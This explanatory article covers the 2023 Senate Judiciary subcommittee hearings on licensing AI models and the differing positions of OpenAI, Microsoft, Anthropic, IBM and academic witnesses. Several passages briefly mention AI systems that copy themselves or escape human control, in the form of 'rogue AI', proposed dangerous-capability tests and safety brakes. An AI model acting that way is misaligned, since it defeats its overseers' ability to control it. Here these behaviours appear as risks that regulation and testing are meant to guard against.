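# How technology companies disagreed over AI licensing in the 2023 Senate Judiciary hearings

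## The three hearings and the licensing proposal

In 2023 a subcommittee of the United States Senate held three hearings on the regulation of artificial intelligence. All three considered whether a company should need a government license before it releases a powerful AI model. American law already required licenses for drivers and pharmacists, but not for building or publishing an AI model. At the first hearing, the head of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, proposed requiring licenses for the most capable systems. By the third, the subcommittee's two leaders had put a licensing regime at the top of an outline for legislation, and technology companies had openly disagreed about licensing.

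The Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law held the three hearings. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, was its ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. *Blumenthal & Hawley To Hold Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), published by Blumenthal's office, lists the subcommittee's jurisdiction as legal issues around technology and social media platforms, including online privacy and civil rights. A hearing doesn't change the law, but witnesses testify under oath, and senators can use their answers when drafting a bill. Nine people testified across the three hearings, five from companies and four from universities.

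| Date in 2023 | Title, after "Oversight of A.I." | From companies | From universities |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 16 | Rules for Artificial Intelligence | Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI; Christina Montgomery, chief privacy and trust officer of IBM | Gary Marcus, emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience, New York University |
| July 25 | Principles for Regulation | Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | Yoshua Bengio, computer scientist, University of Montreal; Stuart Russell, computer scientist, University of California, Berkeley |
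| September 12 | Legislating on Artificial Intelligence | Brad Smith, vice chair and president of Microsoft; William Dally, chief scientist of Nvidia | Woodrow Hartzog, professor of law, Boston University |

Seven companies made voluntary commitments on AI safety to the White House in July, a few days before the second hearing, and eight more, including Nvidia, joined them on the day of the third. At the second hearing, Blumenthal welcomed the commitments but called them "unspecific and unenforceable" (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024). Licensing was one way to give a regulator rules it could enforce.

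### How a license works

Companies can release most software without anyone's approval, and the law deals with any harm afterwards. Under a licensing system, a company must first apply to a regulator and submit evidence, such as safety test results. The regulator grants the license, refuses it, or grants it on conditions that the company must keep meeting. Inspectors check for compliance. If the company breaks the conditions, the regulator can suspend or revoke the license, and the activity has to stop.

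In September, Smith compared AI licensing to driving licenses and the certification of airliners, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2025), the official record of that hearing. When Boeing builds a new plane, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify that it is safe before United Airlines can fly it. Blumenthal then cited the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of other countries looking to American regulators for approval. The same plane also shows that regulators can withdraw approval. They grounded it after two fatal crashes, and Boeing had to make changes before it could carry passengers again.

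Smith's comparisons do not quite match. A driving license belongs to a person, who may then drive almost any ordinary car, while the FAA's certificate belongs to an aircraft design. The testimony likewise includes both a license for a company, which could release one model after another for as long as it kept the license, and a separate license for each model.

The hearings also covered registration and audits. Registration is weaker than licensing because a company must tell the government about its model or training run but does not have to wait for approval. In an audit, an outsider examines a model or a company's procedures and writes a report, but any consequences depend on a separate rule.

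Certification is a finding that a product meets a standard. When the law requires a certificate before a company can proceed, as with airliners, certification is in effect a license. Smith combined the two when he imagined a future model "licensed after it's been, in effect, certified as safe". Under a liability system, by contrast, the company needs no prior permission, but people harmed by its product can sue, and the prospect of paying damages should make the company careful beforehand.

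The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that had called for a pause in AI development earlier that year, distinguished between registration, audits and licensing in its statement on the July hearing. It wanted registration for large groups of computing hardware, so that regulators could see who was able to build powerful systems, and audits for risk and bias. It wanted licenses only for deploying powerful systems, and a developer would have to prove its system "safe, secure, and ethical" to get one.

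### A license to do what?

In his opening statement in May, recorded in Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), Altman suggested a single licensing requirement for both developing and releasing models. These are separate activities, and using a model in a product is a third. In September, Senator Jon Ossoff, a Democrat from Georgia, pressed Smith on the distinction, asking whether the license would be for training a model to a certain level of capability, selling access to it, or buying and deploying it.

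Smith replied that the answer might vary with the scenario, but that it should mostly be a license to deploy. Ossoff asked whether Microsoft would need a license to put one of OpenAI's GPT models into its Office software, or whether GPT would need a license before OpenAI could offer it to Microsoft. Smith said it was more the latter, and brought up Boeing at this point. His license to "deploy" was therefore a license to release a model, and the company that built the model (the developer) would need it, not the company that put the model to use (the deployer). For training, he suggested a lighter requirement that amounts to registration, in which developers might have to disclose to an independent authority when a training run begins and ends.

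A license to train is the most far-reaching kind, because the developer must apply before there is a model to test. The regulator therefore has to judge by the size of the planned computation or the company's record. With a license to release, the regulator can examine a finished model, but the developer may already have trained something dangerous, and it could be stolen from the developer's servers, a risk Amodei raised in July. A license to use applies to the deployer and covers one use at a time, so the same model might need a license to help with medical diagnoses but not to draft emails.

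The effect of revoking a license depends on how the developer released the model. Amodei explained that a company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor how people use it, cut off a user or alter the model. Once the company has published the trained parameters for anyone to download, it can do none of these things. Such a model is called open-weight, though most people in the 2023 debate said "open source". A regulator could still revoke the license for an open-weight model, but people would keep the copies they had already downloaded.

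Amodei asked for tests and audits rather than a license. He told the subcommittee that new models should have to pass safety tests before public release, with outside testers and government national security experts taking part. He did not mind whether a new or existing agency ran the scheme, provided that it started soon. Because developers could not release a model until it passed, the rule would in effect be a license requirement, and Amodei described its effect as "basically prior restraint".

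### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

Blumenthal and Hawley published their Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act shortly before the September hearing. AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), an entry in an online archive of AI laws and proposals, dates it to September 7. The framework is an outline rather than a bill. Blumenthal described it to the witnesses as a blueprint, invited criticism, and hoped for legislation by the end of the year.

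The first of the proposal's five parts is headed "Establish a Licensing Regime Administered by an Independent Oversight Body". In the text from Senator Blumenthal's office, the regime covers companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as OpenAI's GPT-4, and companies that develop models "used in high-risk situations", such as facial recognition. A company could therefore be covered because of either the type of model it develops or how the model is used.

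Under the heading about licensing, the first duty on these companies is to "register with an independent oversight body". Licenses appear in the next sentence. The licensing requirements should include the registration of information about AI models, and a developer would have to maintain four programs to meet them:

- risk management
- testing before deployment
- data governance
- reporting of adverse incidents

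The oversight body could audit companies seeking licenses. It would cooperate with other enforcers, and the senators wanted Congress to consider letting state attorneys general enforce the rules too. It would also monitor technical developments and economic effects, such as changes in employment. Its staff would be subject to strong conflict-of-interest rules. The senators meant these rules to limit regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the interests of the companies it oversees, and the "revolving door" of staff moving between agency and industry.

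The senators asked for both registration and a license, and made registration a requirement for the license. The law firm Akin Gump, in *Sens. Richard Blumenthal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023), summarized the first part of the proposal as a duty to register, while AGORA summarized the same paragraph as a licensing regime for AI developers.

The text omits much of what separates a license from registration. It gives no grounds for refusing an application, no procedure for revoking a license, and no statement of what an unlicensed company may not do. The restriction could cover training, release or use. On September 12, Blumenthal described a regime "for companies that are engaged in high-risk AI development", which suggests training. Smith, who praised the framework at the same hearing, had release in mind.

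The four conditions also concern how a company runs itself. A developer must have a testing program, but the senators set no standard for a model to meet in the tests. Read literally, the conditions describe a license closer to the approval an airline needs to operate than to the FAA's certificate for a plane. The advocacy group Center for AI Policy noted in *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* that a bill based on the framework would also need specific criteria for the high-risk systems that require a license.

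The other four parts deal with matters beyond licensing. On liability, the senators wanted the oversight body and private citizens to be able to hold AI companies accountable for harm. They also wanted Congress to clarify that Section 230, which shields internet platforms from liability for what their users post, does not apply to AI. On national security, they proposed export controls, sanctions and other limits on the transfer of advanced models and hardware to China, Russia, other adversaries and gross violators of human rights. On transparency, developers would disclose essential facts about a model's training data, limitations, accuracy and safety, and providers would mark deepfakes. Users would learn when they were dealing with an AI system, and a public database would list serious incidents. To protect consumers and children, companies that deploy AI in high-risk situations would have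 to install "safety brakes", including notice of AI decisions and a right to human review, and generative AI involving children would face strict limits.

### The academic witnesses

Bengio and Russell both endorsed licensing at the July hearing. Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, wanted to license developers, with "licenses for people and organizations". License holders would have standard duties to evaluate and reduce potential harm and would have to allow independent audits. The rules would also restrict systems that posed unacceptable risk. He wanted an agency as well, because nobody could write every necessary protection into law in advance. By his calculations, which he did not explain at the hearing, the right regulation might cut the chance of a "rogue AI", one that escapes human control, by a factor of 100. He added that some risk would remain because of people who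 ignore the rules.

Russell supported licensing, third-party testing, a national agency and an international coordinating body, and added his own proposal for forced recalls. A system that broke certain rules, for example by defaming real people or helping terrorists build biological weapons, would be removed from the market until its maker could show that it would never do so again. Because a recall could ruin a company, he reasoned, companies would spend their own money on understanding their systems. By the figures he had seen, investors were putting roughly $10 billion a month into startups pursuing human-level AI, about ten times the National Science Foundation's budget and more than any government agency could match. A recall resembles revoking a license, but a government could order a recall without having licensed anything.

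In Hendrix's transcript of the May hearing, Marcus asked that independent scientists have access to AI systems before their wide release, as part of a safety evaluation like a clinical trial. Drug companies run such trials because the Food and Drug Administration can refuse to let them sell a drug. The comparison therefore suggests requiring a license to release AI systems, although Marcus did not mention permission in his opening statement.

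Hartzog took no position on licensing itself in September. He called audits, assessments and certifications "half measures" that are necessary but not enough, because companies treat them as box-checking and don't change their business model. He asked for rules on how companies design AI systems, duties of loyalty and care toward the people whose data they hold, and bans on some practices, including emotion recognition and predictive policing. He praised the framework for using many tools, but his objection also applies to its licensing proposal, since a company could maintain all four required programs and still sell a product that Hartzog would ban.

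## OpenAI and Microsoft: license the most capable models

OpenAI and Microsoft both told the subcommittee that the government should license the most capable AI models, and they gave similar reasons. OpenAI's Altman had in mind future models more powerful than any on the market in 2023. Microsoft's Smith also wanted licenses for the data centers that run such models and, in his spoken answers, for some high-risk uses of AI. Amodei, whose company competed with OpenAI, asked for a similar result without calling it a license.

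### The argument for permission before release

The companies based their case on how much harm a powerful model could do and how soon. Amodei gave the most concrete version in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023). Over the previous six months, Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts had studied whether AI could help someone misuse biology. Some of the steps require specialist knowledge that isn't on Google or in textbooks. The AI systems of 2023 could fill in some of those steps, though "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei saw a substantial risk that, unless developers added safeguards, AI systems would fill in all of the steps within two or three years, which would let many more people attempt a large-scale attack.

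Amodei extrapolated his forecast from growth in the power of AI systems, which he measured roughly by multiplying the number of chips used in training, their speed and the effectiveness of the training algorithms. By his estimates, the number of chips was growing two to five times a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming twice as efficient each year. Together, these rates imply growth of between sixfold and twentyfold a year. This calculation measures the inputs to training and can't show which abilities will result or when. Senators also had little means of checking the biology findings, because Amodei described them only in outline and offered the details in private briefings.

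*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues, 2023), published the same month, made a longer version of the argument. Its many co-authors included OpenAI employees and Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz. The paper gave three reasons why the most capable models, which it called frontier models, need rules of their own. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, a developer can't reliably prevent misuse once people are using a model, and the abilities can spread, for instance when someone steals the model or publishes it. Each reason favors checking a model before release, since a developer may be unable to undo the damage later. The paper called for safety standards, for registration and reporting so that regulators could see what developers were doing, and for some way of making developers comply. The enforcement options it considered included licensing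 and giving a supervisory authority powers to enforce the standards.

The companies were already testing their own models, and Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had all signed the White House commitments in July. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued in his written testimony, *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly* (2023), that the risks were too important, and their possible scale too hard to know, for companies to handle them through self-regulation alone.

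Licensing also looked practical because few companies would need a license. Altman told Senator Cory Booker, a Democrat from New Jersey, that only a small number of companies would ever be able to train the most advanced models, because of the resources required. Booker was worried about that concentration. According to Hendrix's transcript of the May hearing, Altman saw danger in it too, but said it would also give a regulator fewer companies to watch closely. Smith made the same point in September, saying that a model like GPT-4 is expensive to create and fairly easy to regulate when there are "one or two or 10" of them.

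### Altman's three-part answer

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, asked each witness in May to name two or three reforms in plain English. Hendrix records Altman's reply:

1. A new agency would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". It could take the license away and would make sure that companies complied with safety standards.
2. The standards would include tests for dangerous capabilities, which a model would have to pass before release. Altman's example was a test of whether a model could copy itself and escape from its developer's control.
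3. Independent experts, from neither the company nor the agency, would audit whether a model met the standards.

The tests, audits and license depend on one another. Without the tests, the agency would have no standard for refusing a license, and without the audits it would have to rely on the developer's own results. The license makes the tests and audits enforceable, since a company that failed them could lose its license. Senator Lindsey Graham, a Republican from South Carolina, suggested to Altman that the threat of being "taken out of business" would be an incentive to do things right. Altman agreed that an agency should clearly have that power.

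His written testimony for the same hearing was more cautious. In the version reproduced in Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023), Altman asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a capability threshold, along with incentives to comply. The word "or" suggests that a law requiring only registration could have satisfied him. He also wanted companies, experts and other organizations to help write the safety standards and update them regularly. He did not mention revoking licenses in these recommendations.

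Senators sent the witnesses further questions after the hearing. In his June 22 reply, *Questions for the Record* (2023), Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported registration, disclosure and licensing together. He said disclosure would let policymakers see what was coming, provided the government kept the information secure. A license could require its holder to assess a model's risks before release and adopt the best available security and safeguards. He compared this with licensing in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. He left open how to define the models that would need a license and how to avoid burdening smaller firms.

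Kennedy had also asked for the specific tests a model must pass before release. Altman answered by describing how OpenAI made release decisions at the time. For some risks, the company set a numerical target, such as the share of harmful requests a model should refuse. For others, it relied on judgment, including whether its understanding of a risk had "converged" on a stable view that it considered safe enough. OpenAI sent models to an internal safety board if they were likely to have much greater and more novel abilities than earlier ones, but not if they were technically similar to models already released.

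That answer showed that OpenAI could not supply a complete set of tests from its own practice, five weeks after Altman had recommended specific tests with a clear pass mark. He said OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft were actively researching standard tests for dangerous capabilities. A licensing agency set up in 2023 would have had to help develop the tests before it could use them.

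### Future models, not GPT-4

Senator Mazie Hirono, a Democrat from Hawaii, doubted that any license could cover something as vast as AI. She mentioned a fake picture of Donald Trump's arrest that had spread online. In the exchange that Hendrix transcribed, Altman suggested requiring labels on generated images. Hirono pointed out that this would not require a licensing scheme, and Altman agreed. He explained that the license was meant for the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work, rather than for what models could do at the time. He wasn't sure how long reaching AGI would take.

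Most of the harms that senators raised in May, such as election falsehoods, copied songs and damage to children, therefore fell outside the license Altman proposed. He suggested other measures for some of them, including labels and disclosure rules. In his June letter, he also reserved licensing for future models likely to be more capable than those "previously shown to be safe", which would probably have exempted OpenAI's own product. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework, by contrast, covered the developers of models like GPT-4.

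Senator Ossoff asked Altman to define what the law should cover. Hendrix records two possible thresholds. The easier one to write was a compute threshold, which would require a license for any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. The government would have to raise or lower that amount as algorithms became more efficient. Altman preferred a capability threshold, which would cover any model that could do certain things listed by Congress. He thought this would be more accurate but harder to write. He offered to send suggestions later, but Ossoff pressed him for examples right away. Altman named the ability to manipulate a person's behavior or beliefs and the ability to help create new biological agents. Later laws tested whether either kind of threshold works in practice.

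Altman's first example, models that can influence what somebody believes, would cover many more models than his second, models that could help design a pathogen. Earlier in the same hearing, he had told Hawley that the power of existing models to persuade and manipulate was one of his greatest concerns. Read strictly, his first example could have required licenses for models that existed in 2023, though he had just told Hirono that the licensing scheme was for later ones.

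Ossoff also asked whether the law should ban models with dangerous abilities or only ban the use of those abilities. Altman favored limits both on what a released model is capable of and on what it actually does, so that if one limit failed, the other could still prevent harm.

Altman said repeatedly that the license should spare smaller developers. He told Ossoff that he did not want to stop startups, individual researchers or open-source projects, and that less capable models could follow "a different framework". When Senator Peter Welch, a Democrat from Vermont, asked about the dangers of a new agency, Altman said regulation could slow American industry until China or another country moved ahead, and could impose a burden that OpenAI could carry but a smaller company could not. He thought the pressure should fall mainly on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. He added that small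 developers would still have to follow some rules, since a smaller model can also cause great harm, but he did not say what those rules should be.

### Microsoft's three layers

Smith gave the subcommittee a more detailed design. He divided AI into three layers and proposed rules for each, on the principle that the law should put each duty on the company able to carry it out.

| Layer | What it contains | What Smith proposed |
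|---|---|---|
| Applications | Products that people use, such as ChatGPT or a bank's tool for assessing loans | Enforcement of existing law, plus licenses for some high-risk uses |
| Models | The trained systems that power applications | A license for developers of the most capable models; no new law for most others |
| Cloud infrastructure | Data centers with specialized AI chips, where developers train and run models | A license for operators of data centers that run the most capable models |

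Smith was least consistent about applications. In his written testimony, he used the example of a bank that assesses mortgage applicants with AI. Racial discrimination in lending is already illegal, so he saw no need for a new law, only for regulators and courts that knew how to apply the existing one. But before the subcommittee, he told Blumenthal that some of the highest-risk applications should need a government license, as the most advanced models should. A company could not offer either "until you pass through that gate". At the September hearing, he also warned that one agency and one license could not deal with everything. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, would still approve new drugs and would have to learn to assess the AI involved.

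Smith listed what a license for the model layer might require. The developer would notify the regulator before starting a large training run, check the model for dangerous or unexpected abilities, and pass several other checkpoints. Internal and external experts would test the model extensively before release, and monitoring would continue afterward. License holders and the regulator would share information. Smith also wanted countries with similar safety goals to recognize one another's evaluations. He compared this to aviation, where common standards from the International Civil Aviation Organization let an airliner fly from Brussels to New York without a refit.

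The license he described in writing would apply to developers and cover both development and release, which is broader than the license to release that he described to Ossoff. He said that to keep the government from slowing everything down, the system would need agreed industry standards for training, national regulation and some international coordination. In the September transcript, he cites civil aviation, which has worked this way since the 1940s.

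Smith's comparison with airliner certification depends on inspectors being able to find out what a model will do before the public uses it, and all three companies had doubts about that. Smith wrote that developers can often discover the limits of a complex model's abilities only in practice, for instance through controlled releases to users. Amodei said that the science of testing AI was much less developed than that of testing planes and cars, and that it was hard to find all of a system's bad behaviors without deploying it widely. In the written testimony that Digital Watch reproduced, Altman cited the same difficulty to defend OpenAI's practice of releasing models to gradually larger groups and correcting faults along the way.

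This weakens the case for a single examination before release, but there is still a case for a license. A regulator could approve a small release first, require monitoring, and allow a wider release later. Smith's proposals for deployment controls and later monitoring would allow this. Such a system would resemble drug trials more than the certification of a finished plane, and much of the regulator's work would come after the first approval.

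Smith also cited the proposed license in answer to a question about trust. Hawley wanted him to raise the minimum age for Microsoft's chatbot, Bing Chat, which both men believed was 13. Smith said the chatbot benefited schoolchildren and described how quickly Microsoft fixed faults. Hawley objected that the company would be learning from its failures with children. In the September transcript, Smith replies that he is not asking for trust, and "That's why you have a licensing obligation". Hawley reminded him that no such obligation existed. The license Smith described might not have settled the matter, since a model can pass tests for dangerous capabilities and still be unsuitable for a 13-year-old.

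### Licensed data centers and "know your customer"

Microsoft's proposal for data centers went beyond anything OpenAI requested. Smith first proposed that AI controlling critical infrastructure, such as a power grid or a city's traffic, have a "safety brake" that could detect unintended behavior and switch the system off. He compared it to Elisha Otis's elevator brake, which eased people's fear of a snapped cable because it would catch the falling car, and which cities later required by law.

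Under Smith's plan, regulators would first decide which systems needed a brake. They could start with highly capable systems that affect large networks, deal with physical inputs and outputs, operate with some independence, and could cause large-scale harm if they failed. Developers would build the brake into the system, and companies using it would have to test it regularly and prove that people remained in control. These systems could run only in licensed data centers, whose operators could step in if the first brake failed. Smith acknowledged that few AI systems had that kind of control in 2023, but he wanted the rules written before such systems became common.

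Smith combined this with duties he called "KY3C", for "know your customer, cloud and content". The first came from banking law, which makes banks check who their customers are so that they don't unknowingly move money for criminals or terrorists. In sensitive cases, a cloud company would likewise have to know who was using a highly capable model on its servers. Under "know your cloud", the model's developer would have to use a licensed data center with proven protection against attacks. "Know your content" meant telling people when AI had produced or altered an image or recording, for example with a watermark. Smith accepted that lawmakers would need to balance these checks against privacy and freedom of expression.

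Licensing data centers would let a government enforce its rules at a place it could inspect, even though the models themselves are files that people can copy. In September Smith said the United States could let Nvidia sell chips to a country it had some qualms about, provided that the chips went to a trusted, licensed data center that knew its customers and blocked certain uses. The plan depends on developers needing such data centers. Smith also raised a harder case with Ossoff, in which a university researcher creates a small open-source model that does only four things well. It would need fewer chips and less data than GPT-4, but someone might use it to create a dangerous virus. Smith's partial answer was that Microsoft was building safeguards into its data centers so that open-source models could run there without causing that kind of harm, but those safeguards would not affect a copy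 running on someone else's computer.

Microsoft developed models and ran data centers, so under these rules it would have needed licenses as a data-center operator and as the developer of any highly capable model. It also put OpenAI's models into its own products and sold other companies access to models, which they could use in its data centers. Developers of highly capable models would have had to use licensed infrastructure, so those without their own would have had to rent it from Microsoft or a competitor. OpenAI already depended on Microsoft for supercomputers and a multibillion-dollar investment, as Altman explained in testimony that Digital Watch reproduced.

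This position gave Smith practical knowledge of where a rule could work, but it also gave Microsoft a commercial interest in where it applied, as critics of licensing quickly pointed out. The duties would also have placed burdens on Microsoft, including security standards, customer checks and lost sales. Smith told Blumenthal that keeping technology from people who would abuse others' rights was "the best reason in the world to lose some business".

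### Anthropic: mandatory tests without a license

Amodei did not use the word "license" in his written testimony, but his proposal for compulsory safety tests went almost as far as Altman's proposals, and in one respect further. He suggested that Congress extend to all models the kind of testing that a few companies had promised the White House. Tests of whether a model could help with biological, cyber or radiological attacks would come first. Others could cover bias, privacy, child safety and whether a system could escape human control.

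Models would also be tested at regular checkpoints during training, so that developers could find and deal with dangerous abilities before continuing. Smith's license to release, as he explained it to Ossoff, would require only disclosure during training. Amodei also wanted strict cybersecurity rules for companies that store advanced models, because a thief who copied a model would escape every rule about its release.

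Amodei's tests could block a model, but they did not involve a license that a company could lose. A company whose model failed could fix it and try again, whereas under Altman's scheme the agency could withdraw the license for the whole effort. Amodei suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) oversee the testing, because its mandate is measurement and evaluation. He also asked for money for research into testing, and doubted that the regime would be effective without it.

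Amodei was the most open of the three in saying that strict standards might slow development substantially, because developers found AI hard to control even when they made safety a priority. He wrote that this "may be a necessary outcome", though he hoped that companies would instead compete to be the first to meet the standards. Altman had told Welch that slowing American industry was one of the dangers of regulation. To address that worry, Amodei proposed tightening control of the supply of chips and chipmaking equipment, which he thought would give the United States a large enough lead to adopt strict rules at home.

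### Later changes of position

Altman later turned against government approval before release. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on May 8, 2025, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, asked him about following the European Union toward a system of prior approval for AI. Altman replied that it would be "disastrous". Two years earlier he had asked for a form of prior approval himself, with an agency that would license the most capable models and set tests for them to pass before release. He had also warned Welch in 2023 that regulation might let China move ahead, but he treated that then as a danger for the designers of a licensing agency to avoid, and by 2025 as a reason not to require approval at all.

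Anthropic also moved toward a weaker form of control. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the draft would have let the government stop a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. In 2023 Amodei had wanted the developer to show that a model met the standards before anyone could use it, whereas the draft would have put the burden of proof on the government. The people evaluating models would not have needed a license either. Safety advocates objected that the draft was weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic promised to rewrite a different part, a passage overriding some state laws, which it said was "not precise enough".

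## IBM: regulate uses, not the technology

Christina Montgomery of IBM testified beside Altman in May but asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, such as deciding who gets a loan, and to have existing agencies enforce the rules. Several senators doubted that this would be enough, and under questioning she conceded that some AI tools might need a license. By September, IBM opposed any licensing regime for AI.

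### Precision regulation

IBM called its approach "precision regulation" and had promoted it since before ChatGPT existed. Fortune (2020) reported in January of that year that the company wanted industry and governments to develop standards together. One aim was to prevent algorithms that rely on historical data from denying African Americans fair access to housing. Such an algorithm does one job, so a regulator can readily tell what it is for.

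By 2023 the debate was about models that can do thousands of jobs, and IBM applied the same approach to them. A wrench can help assemble a desk or an airplane, wrote Montgomery (2023), in *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM*, but the rules for desks and airplanes are not mainly about the wrench. She considered it a "serious error" to regulate generative AI apart from its applications. Her proposal had four parts:

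- **Different rules for different risks.** The strictest rules would apply to the most dangerous uses. A chatbot that recommends restaurants would face fewer rules than a system that supports decisions on credit, housing or employment.
- **Defined high-risk uses.** Official guidance would name the uses that are inherently high-risk, based partly on how severe and how likely the harm is.
- **Disclosure.** People would know when they were dealing with an AI system and whether they could reach a human instead.
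- **Impact assessments.** For higher-risk uses, companies would have to test their systems for bias and other effects on the public, and attest that they had done so.

In her written testimony, Montgomery called for a law requiring developers to disclose technical information about how they built a model, how it performs and what data they trained it on. She did not limit this duty to high-risk uses, so it would regulate the model itself, contrary to the slogan, though only by requiring information. IBM already published fact sheets of this kind, which she compared to nutrition labels.

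She also wanted companies that develop or use AI to appoint a lead official for AI ethics and set up an ethics board, and was open to making this compulsory. IBM's own board had helped the company decide to stop selling general-purpose facial recognition entirely, rather than refuse only its riskiest uses.

### One model, two uses

In a policy paper, IBM (2023) proposed an initial risk assessment for each AI system, based on the potential harm from its intended use, how much of the work is automated, and how heavily the end user relies on the result. An employer's use of a language model to rank job applicants would be rated high-risk, especially if the model rejected people before anyone had read their applications. An entertainment company's use of the same model to write jokes would be rated low-risk.

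The employer would then have to assess the tool's impact, including any bias against groups of applicants, attest to the results, and tell applicants that it was using AI. Montgomery also wanted companies that deploy high-risk systems to keep monitoring and retesting them. The entertainment company would have to tell people they were dealing with an AI system, but would have few other duties. The model's developer would publish the same technical information in both cases and would not need permission to release the model.

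A model could pass the licensing scheme Altman proposed, which tests for dangerous capabilities, and still rank job applicants unfairly. IBM's rules could address that unfairness but would not require anyone to check the model for dangerous capabilities before release.

### Existing agencies and reasonable care

Montgomery explained her opposition to a new agency most fully in "Why a single AI regulator just won't work", an opinion article published in The Hill a week after the hearing. She wanted Congress to make "every agency an AI agency", arguing that a regulator devoted to AI would know little about the industries that use it. The Federal Railroad Administration understands railroads, she argued, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration already regulates cars, so it should also regulate the AI that drives them. She added that a new body would take years to create and would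 increase existing overlaps in authority.

When Welch asked at the hearing about the perils of a new agency, she had also mentioned the risk of failing to hold companies accountable for harm they were already causing. Existing law applies to some of that harm. In her example, a company that discriminates in granting credit or hiring is responsible whether it relied on an AI tool or a human.

She also told Graham that IBM wanted liability to depend on "a reasonable care standard". Under that standard, a company is liable if it failed to take the precautions a sensible company would have taken. The company chooses its own precautions and defends them in court if something goes wrong.

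Hawley suggested giving anyone harmed by AI a new federal right to sue, which IBM opposed. When Blumenthal remarked that a duty of care would fit that idea, Montgomery replied, "that's exactly right", according to Hendrix. But three weeks later, Montgomery (2023), in *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery*, told senators that the rules should be enforced through agencies "rather than through a private right of action". She saw no need for a new liability framework, because courts could work through most cases under existing common law. She also wanted federal rules to override state laws on similar matters.

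This approach suited IBM's business. Montgomery told the subcommittee that IBM was not a consumer-facing company and helped business clients with tasks such as managing supply chains and detecting fraud. In Tyler Morning Telegraph's *IBM exec explains the difference between it and prominent AI competitors*, she said the company focused on "enabling our clients to be AI creators". If the law regulates uses, many of the duties fall on those clients, some of which, such as banks, already have regulators and staff who deal with them. IBM also sold software for governing AI as part of the watsonx platform, which it had announced a week before the hearing. Clients with more rules to follow would have more reason to buy that software.

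Montgomery wrote that she did not oppose a new agency out of corporate self-interest. IBM did accept some risk to itself, since it wanted the law to hold both the creators and users of AI liable. In an October 2023 interview, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, argued that companies would build safer systems if they could be taken to court for breaking the law.

### The senators' objections

Graham asked Montgomery whether she agreed with Altman that a new agency should oversee AI. She said she would build on what already existed. He asked again, and she said she didn't think the country needed one. He then asked whether a company should need a license to produce one of these tools. In Hendrix's transcript she replies, "some of them potentially, yes", and returns to the need to define risks.

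Graham had asked about producing a tool, which suggests a license for development. Montgomery did not say which activity she would license, but her next words suggest that she meant high-risk uses. Licensing a few dangerous uses would fit precision regulation, as the strictest of its "different rules for different risks". Smith proposed something similar in September for the highest-risk applications. If Montgomery did mean high-risk uses, IBM and Microsoft agreed that some uses might need a license, but disagreed about whether the most capable models should need one regardless of use.

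Graham said he couldn't understand how IBM could see no need for an agency for perhaps the most transformative technology ever. Montgomery began to describe existing authorities, but Graham cut her off and soon turned to Altman. Her article in The Hill contains the rest of her answer.

Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, questioned whether those authorities were strong enough. He first asked about the European Union's AI Act, then still a draft, which sorted AI systems by risk. Montgomery called it "very consistent" with precision regulation. She then argued that waiting for a new agency would delay action on existing risks, and that current regulators had said they could act within their own fields. Coons objected that these bodies lacked money and many of the legal powers they needed. Hendrix's rush transcript has "absolutely" and "correct" in the middle of his sentence, probably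 interjections by Montgomery. Coons moved on to Marcus without asking her for a remedy.

In The Hill, she addressed the point about money, arguing that Congress should give agencies the resources to build AI expertise by hiring specialists and working with businesses and universities. She also proposed an AI Center of Competence, which would advise the agencies but have no power to regulate.

Her answer on legal powers was weaker. In her June letter, she asked for "mechanisms for identifying gaps", meaning harms that existing agencies could not effectively remedy. She accepted that Coons might be right about the gaps, but proposed no specific powers to fill them. She did support a national privacy law, which would have closed one gap that Coons mentioned.

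Her proposal also required someone to list the dangerous uses in advance. Kennedy asked whether she wanted a law that allowed some uses of AI and prohibited others, and she answered that Congress needed to define the highest-risk uses. Booker later objected that nobody knew what all of those uses would be. He pointed out that several federal agencies regulate cars, including one for emissions and another for safety. When he asked whether she could imagine the need for a specialized, nimble agency for AI, she said, "Oh, absolutely."

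Booker asked her, for the record, to encourage Congress to work out the right agency. She ended her answer with "So, yes", but it was less than he had asked for: she encouraged Congress to make sure it had the skills and resources to regulate uses of AI and understand emerging risks. A week later, she wrote that a stand-alone regulator would not fulfill its purpose. Her Center of Competence could have helped agencies notice new risks, which partly answers Booker's objection, but an agency would still have needed legal authority to act on them.

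Hirono raised the most difficult problem for IBM. A person can ask an AI tool for a joke, she said, and then use the same tool for something like election fraud. She did not see how a law based on uses could separate the two. Short of time, she moved on before Montgomery could reply.

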